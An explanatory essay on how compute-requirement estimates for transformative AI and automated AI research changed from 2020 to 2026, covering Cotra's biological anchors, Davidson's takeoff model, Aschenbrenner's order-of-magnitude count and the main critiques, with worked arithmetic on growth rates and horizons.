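# How estimates of the compute needed to automate AI research changed, 2020 to 2026

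## What a compute requirement estimate is and how it can be revised

A compute requirement estimate is a rough figure for how much computation it would take to train an AI system that can do a specified kind of work. Forecasters combine it with the growth rate of the computation supply to guess when the system could exist. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, traces this approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 Moravec had revised the date to 2040.

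Most current work derives from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have since changed the numbers and the dates many times. They have often changed the target too, and many now ask about AI that could do the work of AI researchers. Readers need a few units and one formula to tell these changes apart.

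### The units

One FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a neural network means running it on many examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. As a rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads the token, and working out the adjustment takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3e23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros).

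FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. The two terms look alike and are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes them in its 2022 explainer of Cotra's report. A machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s would need nine and a half years to do GPT-3's training. Ten thousand of these machines working perfectly in parallel would need about eight hours, but the training compute would be the same.

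Because the figures range so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. 1e36 is 13 OOMs larger than 1e23, and a factor of three is about half an OOM. It is easy to make mistakes with exponents. For example, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a successor to Cotra's report, Davidson (2023) puts the gap between a 3e24 FLOP training run and a requirement of 1e36 FLOP at under 7.5 OOMs, but it is about 11.5.

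Researchers also find methods that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute, or greater capability with the same compute. This is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The term "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also count and may explain much of the gain.

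Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one measure by multiplying physical training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Davidson illustrates this by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 methods is worth ten with 2020 methods. A training run of 1e25 FLOP in 2025 would then amount to 1e26 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2020 FLOP.

### Where requirement and supply meet

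Cotra's report and most of its successors use the same basic method. The forecaster picks a year, usually 2020, and estimates how much training compute it would take to reach the milestone with that year's algorithms. This is the compute requirement, which Cotra calls "2020 training FLOP requirements". The forecaster then projects how fast effective compute will grow as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The forecast date is the year in which the effective compute of the largest training run reaches the requirement.

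The compute requirement is a hypothetical quantity. Nobody in 2020 could have paid for the training run, so nobody can measure what it would have produced. Davidson describes the requirement as enough compute for the experts of 2020 to have trained the system, if they also had two to five years to experiment with that compute and design a training run.

This assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that the framework could work, partly because he expected a paradigm change that no efficiency multiplier could represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to building an aeroplane, which was impossible in 1900 and possible in 1920. The essay finds no such change in AI up to 2026. That counts in the framework's favour, though it covers only the progress AI has already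 made. The framework can also account for some of the doubt by assigning some probability to the case in which no amount of compute would be enough.

The point where compute meets the requirement can be drawn in two ways. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied a draft of Davidson's report, shows the requirement falling as algorithms improve and physical compute rising to meet it. Other accounts hold the requirement fixed and show effective compute rising. If R is the requirement in base-year FLOP, C(t) is the physical compute of the largest training run after t years, and A(t) is the algorithmic gain by then, the lines cross when R / A(t) = C(t) in the first version. In the second, they cross when R equals effective compute, A(t) × C(t), which is the same equation rearranged.

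If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the date follows from a single division:

years = log(requirement / current compute) / log(annual growth factor)

With base-ten logarithms, the numerator is the remaining distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the denominator is the speed in OOMs per year.

This worked example starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and considers two possible requirements. The first is 1e36 FLOP, Davidson's median for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks. The second is 1e31 FLOP, a lower value also used in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The example uses two annual growth rates from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*: 3.6x, which Cotra and Davidson expected, and 10.7x, which later data showed.

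| Requirement (2020 FLOP) | Distance from GPT-3 | Years at 3.6x a year | Years at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 12.5 OOMs | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| 1e31 | 7.5 OOMs | 13.5 | 7.3 |

The same essay also uses 3.6x for the measured growth of physical compute alone, with algorithms adding a further 3.0x. So the two columns can equally represent growth without and with algorithmic progress.

This is simplified arithmetic, not any author's model. Cotra and Davidson both start from a probability distribution over requirements, so they produce a probability for each year. Neither holds growth constant. From human investment alone, Davidson has effective compute growing by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Davidson's full model also includes AI speeding up its own development. The division also assumes that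 the system will exist in the same year that enough compute becomes available.

### Three ways to change the date

A forecaster who lowers the estimated requirement for the milestone from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP, and who expects 3.6x growth a year, brings the forecast date forward by nine years. The medians Cotra gives for the report's main family of estimates range from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP, depending on how long one assumes a model must act before its trainers can score a single data point. That range of seven OOMs is worth almost thirteen years at 3.6x, and nearly seven years even at 10.7x, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats it as minor next to the twelve OOMs to be crossed.

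New evidence about growth also changes the date. If the requirement stays at 1e36 but the growth estimate rises from 3.6x to 10.7x, the date comes forward by ten years, although the forecaster's view of how hard the task is has not changed. A reader who saw only the two dates and assumed growth of 3.6x for both would wrongly infer that the requirement had dropped by nearly six OOMs, to about 2e30. In the table, a requirement of 1e36 with fast growth is met before one of 1e31 with slow growth, despite being 100,000 times larger.

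An earlier forecast date does not necessarily mean a lower compute requirement. Davidson's model has a median year of 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's 2053, but uses the same distribution of training requirements. The difference comes from higher projected spending on the largest training run, AI speeding up research, and the possibility that developers could reach full automation sooner by running systems on enormous amounts of compute.

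The milestone can also change, and this is the hardest revision to spot. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI that can perform all cognitive tasks requires 1e36 FLOP, while AI that can perform a fifth of them, by economic value, requires 1e32. At 3.6x growth per year, a forecaster who switched from the full milestone to the partial one would cut the wait from 22.5 years to about 15 without learning anything new about AI. In the formula, this looks the same as a lower estimate for the original milestone, because both reduce the same number. Readers can tell them apart only by checking how the milestone is defined.

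Definitions vary even within one forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives separate dates for AI that can take over a company's coding, AI that can take over its AI research, and AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. It estimates its requirement by extrapolating results on a benchmark of coding tasks, whereas Cotra and Davidson relied on comparison with the brain. Dates from these forecasts can therefore differ because the forecasts define the milestone differently, estimate the requirement differently, or both.

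The revisions also interact, because faster growth reduces how far a change in the requirement moves the date it is met. With growth of 3.6x a year, changing the requirement by one order of magnitude moves that date by 1.8 years. With growth of 10.7x, it moves the date by a little under one year.

### Requirements in the FLOP of different years

Compute requirements in 2020 FLOP and 2026 FLOP are in different units, much like prices in 2020 dollars and 2026 dollars. Dividing the older figure by the gain in algorithmic efficiency between those years converts it to 2026 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the gain over six years is 3^6, or 729, so 1e36 in 2020 FLOP becomes about 1.4e33 in 2026 FLOP. Without the conversion, the requirement would seem to have been revised down by almost three orders of magnitude when the estimate hadn't changed.

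A requirement and the training compute it is compared with must also use the same base year for algorithms. A requirement in 2026 FLOP already accounts for algorithmic progress up to 2026, so it should be compared with the physical compute of a 2026 training run. Multiplying that compute by the algorithmic gain since 2020 would count six years of progress twice.

The conversion is very uncertain because nobody knows the rate of progress well. In 2026 Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate was around 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. Applying 10x to all six years gives a converted requirement of 1e30 FLOP, over a thousand times lower than at 3x. The ends of the interval give 1.6e34 and about 6e25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would pass 1e26 FLOP by 2026, so the 6e25 figure would put AI able to do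 all cognitive work within reach of several companies already. That figure cannot be right, so either progress was slower than 50x a year over the period or 1e36 was too low.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes larger training runs. Because the gain grew with scale, a multiplier measured at one level of compute does not carry over to another. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially relative to one reference algorithm and not at all relative to another.

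Epoch AI notes that the paper's largest experiment used around 1e18 FLOP and that the paper extrapolates from there to 1e23, five OOMs higher. A requirement of 1e36 is another 13 OOMs higher, so any factor used to convert it from one year's algorithms to another's has to hold at a scale where nobody has trained a model.

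## Estimates from comparison with the brain and evolution, 2020

In 2020 nobody had trained anything close to transformative AI, so forecasters had no comparable training runs to extrapolate from. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it had taken to produce the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. There are several reasonable answers, depending on whether one counts a single childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra worked out six, called the biological anchors, and weighted each by how likely it seemed to be the right guide.

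### From a brain to a training run

The calculation begins with the brain's speed, which Joe Carlsmith had just estimated in a report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals per second. Counting each signal as one FLOP gives between 1e13 and 2e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Cotra used 1e15 FLOP/s as the central value.

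Cotra then added a factor of ten, because machines that people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A rough check against AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, supported this, since AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. The resulting estimate was that the model would perform 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading).

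The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. In typical networks each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time the network runs, and a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Dividing 1e16 FLOP per second by the product of these two figures gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

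The training compute then follows from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with α around 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point takes up.

### How the horizon multiplies the requirement

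Effective horizon length is how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a language model predicting the next word, it is about a second, because the trainers can score each guess immediately. If a model spent two subjective years on a theorem and was graded only at the end, each data point would take about 60 million times as much computation.

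Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. It has 3e9 parameters, performs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700, training takes 2e25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. (Cotra's printed calculation uses 1e11 as the parameter count, but only 3e9 gives this result.) Training the same model would cost about $60,000 if a one-second horizon were enough, and nearly $2 trillion if the horizon were a year.

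Nobody knew which horizon transformative AI would need, and Cotra called this the biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from the fact that neural networks learn much more slowly than people. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas professional players need a few years. An AI that could take over most jobs, or do the hardest parts of research, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. People evolved that ability through selection over generations, so trainers might also need to observe months or years of behaviour to tell which of two models learns better.

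Other considerations suggest a shorter horizon. Trainers can have a model imitate experts, or reward steps that people judge likely to help later. Long reasoning breaks down into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, trained with a horizon of about two minutes, beat strong human players in games of about 20 minutes.

Most real tasks mix skills that play out over different lengths of time, and the average length, or effective horizon, is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80 percent to 20 percent lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

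Cotra therefore split the brain-sized network into three anchors with different horizons. The short band runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium band from there to 1.7 weeks, and the long band up to 32 years. (Cotra's text starts the long band at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, since each band is supposed to span three orders of magnitude.)

### The other three anchors

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what was used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

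Even then, much of the distribution lay within what companies could already afford, and Cotra reasoned that some company would have built the system if so little compute were enough. The report therefore ruled out values below 1e23 FLOP and discounted those up to 1e27, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 1e28. Recent progress could equally count against the high anchors, since deep learning was advancing faster than one might expect if the goal required fifteen orders of magnitude more compute. Cotra did not adjust those anchors to reflect this.

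For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the computation per second of all the animals alive at a typical moment. The typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra treated the whole population as 1e21 nematode worms at 10,000 FLOP/s each. The product is 1e41 FLOP. Cotra thought engineers could easily improve on evolution, which used needlessly large populations and very noisy tests of fitness, but did not lower the figure because it might have left out some computation.

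The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but replaces the parameter count with the 7.5e8 bytes in human DNA. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes, each of which grows into a large brain, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if the shortcut worked, someone could have trained the video game learner for two or three million dollars, but nobody had.

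| Anchor | Basis | Median, 2020 FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's size, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around one year | 1e38 | 15% |
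| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

Some summaries of the report give different figures. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP for the three horizons, which correspond to the bottom of each band rather than the middle. Putting only the central values into the formula does not reproduce the table. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 2e35 FLOP for the medium horizon, seven times Cotra's median, which comes from a probability distribution for each input.

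The last row covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra could see an argument for giving this a probability of 25 percent, but not 50 percent. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

### The combined requirement and the dates

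Cotra combined the anchors into a single distribution. Its median is near 1e35 FLOP in a rough reconstruction that gives each anchor a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two or three orders of magnitude. A training run of that size would have cost a billion billion dollars at 2020 prices.

To estimate a date, Cotra projected when someone could afford the required computation. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. Cotra also expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms were expected to halve the computation required every two to three years. That guess relied on one study of image classifiers, and algorithms improved much faster.

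These rates put effective compute at about 1.6e27 FLOP in 2025. It then grows 2.5x a year until spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, and 1.8x a year after that, reaching 1e35 around 2047. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's growth rate as 3.6x a year, which is faster than either post-2025 rate.) In the full model, progress in hardware and algorithms also eventually levels off, and the median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The model gives about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. If the requirement exceeds every anchor, Cotra assumes transformative AI will not arrive this century.

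The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the dates depend on these growth rates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records). They forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but not the compute requirement. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, with the requirement unchanged, moves the median date to about 2090. Cotra had by then moved her own median date earlier, to 2040.

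The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, halving the compute required every 1.6 years, so their later date came from their forecasts of hardware prices and spending. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to grow by only 6 to 11 percent a year until 2050. But developers had already spent about $60 million on a single run in 2023. The date of 2090 is therefore weak evidence of how hard transformative AI is to build.

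### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with the brain altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

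Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky would take an anchor based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions. This is a good reply because it relies on an observed pattern and does not require brains and neural networks to work alike. But it supports only a loose estimate, which is all Karnofsky claimed. He had titled an earlier essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

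Yudkowsky's argument about algorithms is harder to answer. If better algorithms only save compute, researchers using 2006 methods and about fifty times the computing power should have been able to match any 2021 result. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with several layers.

In a reply that *Biological Anchors* quotes, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, gave evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand. But Christiano added that software looks far more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs basically cannot scale up that far.

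The idea of a fixed saving works for levels of performance that old methods could reach, but it may fail for new levels, such as transformative AI. Cotra allowed for this by assigning a 10 percent probability to a requirement above every anchor, but anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky's examples would want to assign more. That would make the forecast less certain and, if nothing else changed, later. Yudkowsky still expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because researchers would be looking for better approaches in the meantime.

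*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises a different complaint, from the blogger nostalgebraist, that the model adds little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable. In nostalgebraist's figures from the model, about three orders of magnitude of hardware improvement raise the probability of transformative AI from 34 to 52 percent, and four more raise it to 78 percent.

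Those steps are about what one should expect. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude that becomes affordable adds around five or six percentage points, whether through cheaper chips, bigger budgets or better algorithms. The result does depend on the assumed growth rate, but the model is still useful for turning that rate into a date. Nostalgebraist's criticism that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things was stronger. By Cotra's own account, most of the effort went into the requirement and the least into algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the largest error.

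A third problem came from research published after the report. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same training compute. Their results suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes α equal to 1 rather than 0.8.

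For a model with 3e14 parameters, this rule gives 6e15 data points. Cotra's formula with K at 1,700 gives about 6.5e14, so the requirement rises roughly ninefold. But Chinchilla also showed that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one. Under the new rule, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so using a model a third as large would cancel the increase. The net effect depends on whether transformative AI needs a network the size of the brain, and Chinchilla offers no evidence on that. Either way, one order of magnitude is small compared with the seven between the short and long horizons.

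### How the anchors look in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concludes that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. He says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average, so using it alone barely changes the model's estimates.

Part of the case for preferring that anchor is weak. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show that AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the time needed to score one piece of training data. A model can learn from data that takes seconds to score and still complete long tasks, as Cotra assumes for her short-horizon anchor. METR's results are therefore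 not evidence against the short-horizon anchor, and may even support it.

A better test is whether training runs have passed an anchor's median without producing transformative AI, which Cotra defined roughly as AI that raises economic growth tenfold. If algorithms improved 3x a year, a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP in 2020. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, and growth has not risen tenfold. This is only moderate evidence against the lifetime anchor, because half of that anchor's probability lies above its median. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the same run is equivalent to 1e32 FLOP, which is also above the short-horizon median.

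Alexander's main claim holds for the median. In the rough reconstruction above, keeping only the medium horizon lowers the median requirement from about 1e35 to 3e34 FLOP. That brings the date forward by about a year at 3.6x annual growth and half a year at 10.7x.

However, the result depends on which anchor one keeps. Keeping only the short horizon lowers the requirement by four orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by seven years at 3.6x growth, while keeping only the long horizon delays it by more than five years. Raising growth from 3.6x to 10.7x shortens the time from GPT-3 to 1e35 FLOP by nine and a half years. The growth rate was therefore the larger error, but confidently choosing the wrong horizon could have caused one nearly as large.

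Dropping the other anchors also makes the forecast much narrower. In the reconstruction, the chance that less than 1e30 FLOP would be enough falls from 11–14 percent to 1–7 percent, and the chance of needing more than 1e40 FLOP falls from about 20 percent to 3 percent or less. Alexander criticises Cotra's model for giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Using only the medium horizon would have made that chance even smaller.

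## The change of target from transformative AI to automated AI research

Every anchor in Cotra's 2020 report estimates the compute needed to train a single model. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described this model as something like GPT-3, but general enough to transform the world if copies of it ran everywhere. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research.

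In August 2022 Cotra published an update that lowered her bar for transformative AI. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering, so long as this made AI progress many times faster. Most later forecasts in this line of work use a version of that target, with different thresholds.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

In Cotra's earlier picture, AI automates science, the world gains far more scientists, and technology advances explosively. In the new picture, AI first automates AI research, which soon produces better AI that automates science and everything else. Cotra gave the example of human researchers who would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist. If AI developers available at that point made the field ten times as fast, it would take one year.

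The change of target lowered two inputs to Cotra's formula for training compute. One field should be easier to automate than all fields, so a smaller model might be enough. The effective horizon could also be shorter. Cotra had expected a long horizon mainly because a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. A model that only has to speed up AI development might not need this ability. Developers could train it on far more code than a programmer reads in a lifetime, then use it on tasks similar to its training tasks.

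In the 2020 formula, moving from the middle of the medium horizon band (8.8 hours) to the middle of the short one (32 seconds) cuts the compute requirement roughly a thousandfold. Making the model ten times smaller cuts it by a further factor of about 63, if computation per parameter stays the same. Together, these changes reduce the requirement by about 4.8 orders of magnitude, equivalent to almost nine years of growth at 3.6x a year.

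Cotra also added a "GPT-N" anchor, for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 for the short-horizon anchor, so it needs about a thirtieth of the compute. Cotra assumed for this anchor that any further training with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its actions, would take far less data than the original training.

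Two other changes affected how soon developers could afford the training run, but not its size. Cotra now thought her 2020 figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. Newer chips gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the chip she had priced, big companies paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about 1.5 times as much of a chip's capacity. She kept the same growth rate, so this was a one-off gain, equal to less than two years of growth at 3.6x a year.

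The other change was to make research spending endogenous, meaning that the model determines it. Cotra had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms, but now wanted progress in both to depend on investment in research, which would rise if AI became profitable, and on how much of the research AI could do itself. Davidson was developing such a model.

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, with the lower bar first and evidence from new models further down. Deep learning had not stalled in those two years, and on some benchmarks models had improved faster than forecasters predicted.

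She had weaker reasons for a later date. Chinchilla implied that models would need more training data, and companies had been slow to turn language models into products that were useful beyond their novelty. The second reason did not last long, since OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later.

| Probability of transformative AI | Year, 2020 view | Year, 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
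| 15% | about 2036 | about 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent. She warned that her numbers were volatile, and some of them fit together poorly, since she gave a 10 percent chance by 2026 but only another 5 percentage points over the following four years. When readers pointed this out, she was tempted to move the 10 percent to 2027 or 2028.

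The yearly chance of transformative AI arriving also drops from almost 4 percent in the late 2030s to 1 percent in the 2040s. Cotra explained that transformative AI is most likely to arrive while training spending is rising fast, and that spending could not keep rising at that pace beyond the 2040s or 2050s. But this explains such a sharp drop only if one is fairly sure that the slowdown will come around 2040.

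### Is AI research easier to automate?

An AI that can do all cognitive work can also do AI research, so automating AI research cannot require more compute than automating all cognitive work. The change of target matters only if automating research requires much less.

In a note to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives several reasons to expect AI research and development (AI R&D) to be among the first fields automated. There is plenty of code to train on, most of the work doesn't involve handling physical objects, and AI was already helping with it in 2023. AI researchers also know their own work best, face fewer regulatory and marketing obstacles when they use AI themselves, and will have a strong financial motive to automate their work as AI improves. Davidson expected that by the time AI could automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks,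 it would have automated 20 to 40 percent of those in AI R&D.

The reasons about data and physical work suggest a lower compute requirement. The reasons about motives and obstacles mainly suggest that companies will automate research soon after they can, which is a claim about deployment.

One objection is that AI research draws on such broad skills that an AI able to do it could do almost anything. A reader of Cotra's update raised this, suggesting that the ability to automate AI development is a prime example of a "deep core of intelligence" that makes other abilities much easier to acquire. Cotra disagreed, noting that coding models were already doing small parts of a researcher's work. She expected them to take on larger and more complex parts gradually, with no sudden jump. This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it doesn't show how much harder the last parts are than the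 first.

### Can short tasks teach research?

Cotra thought AI research was especially well suited to short-horizon training because code records most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. She thought an AI could also make progress by trying many small changes to a network's design or training method and keeping those that work.

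*Long-Form Data Bottlenecks Might Stall AI Progress for Years* argues that training data for long tasks are scarce, and that the shortage could delay even an AI that only has to write code at expert level. Research also takes taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. It may take months to find out whether a direction was right, so taste is hard to teach with methods that rely on feedback within seconds.

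Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to the worry about research taste in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that many of the big advances in machine learning were simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output, and that automated researchers could learn from every paper ever written and every experiment their company had run. The second argument is stronger, because a simple idea can still be hard to pick out beforehand from thousands of equally simple ones.

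Evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on coding and is less clear on research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes rapid progress on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks of this kind that take a person years or even decades. But the author put the probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Someone who thought research was mostly more coding would have given a much higher probability.

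### Would the rest follow soon?

Cotra's ten years would shrink to one only if automation made the whole field ten times as fast, and some readers doubted that it would. One thought that brute-force search would find useful tweaks but might never find the new learning algorithms needed to automate other sciences. Another argued that human labour was not the main limit on AI research, because the fast benchmark progress Cotra had cited came largely from combining fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation, which more researchers would not have supplied.

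Slow experiments could greatly weaken the effect. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the field would still need five and a half years.

One of the two main replies is that AI researchers might choose better experiments and waste fewer, making more progress with the same computers. The other is Davidson's argument that AI able to do 90 percent of cognitive tasks would attract enough investment, and speed up research enough, that the last 10 percent would not take very long. Both replies are plausible, but reaching a factor of ten with either requires assumptions about how far ideas can substitute for computation. The claim that AI research comes first is therefore better supported than the claim that everything else follows quickly.

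### The count of OOMs in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner set the target as AI that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. This means reading the literature, coming up with ideas, testing them in experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. Like Cotra, he argued that AI needs to automate only AI research at first, and that robots and laboratory biology can come later.

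Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He reached this date without using estimates of the brain's computation. He estimated that from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, physical training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. By the end of 2027, he expected 2 to 3 more orders of magnitude from physical compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms. His best guess for the combined gain was about 5, in a range of 3 to 6, which is roughly the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

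Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary school pupil. He reasoned that another jump of that size could take AI to the level of an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think. These gains are not part of the 5 OOMs.

His count is a forecast of how many OOMs will become available. His only estimate of how many are needed is his judgement that about 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4 would be enough, which he bases on the comparison with schoolchildren. GPT-4 could already pass difficult exams while failing at simple tasks, so its school age is a poor guide to what it still had to learn. Equal numbers of OOMs also may not bring equal gains in research ability.

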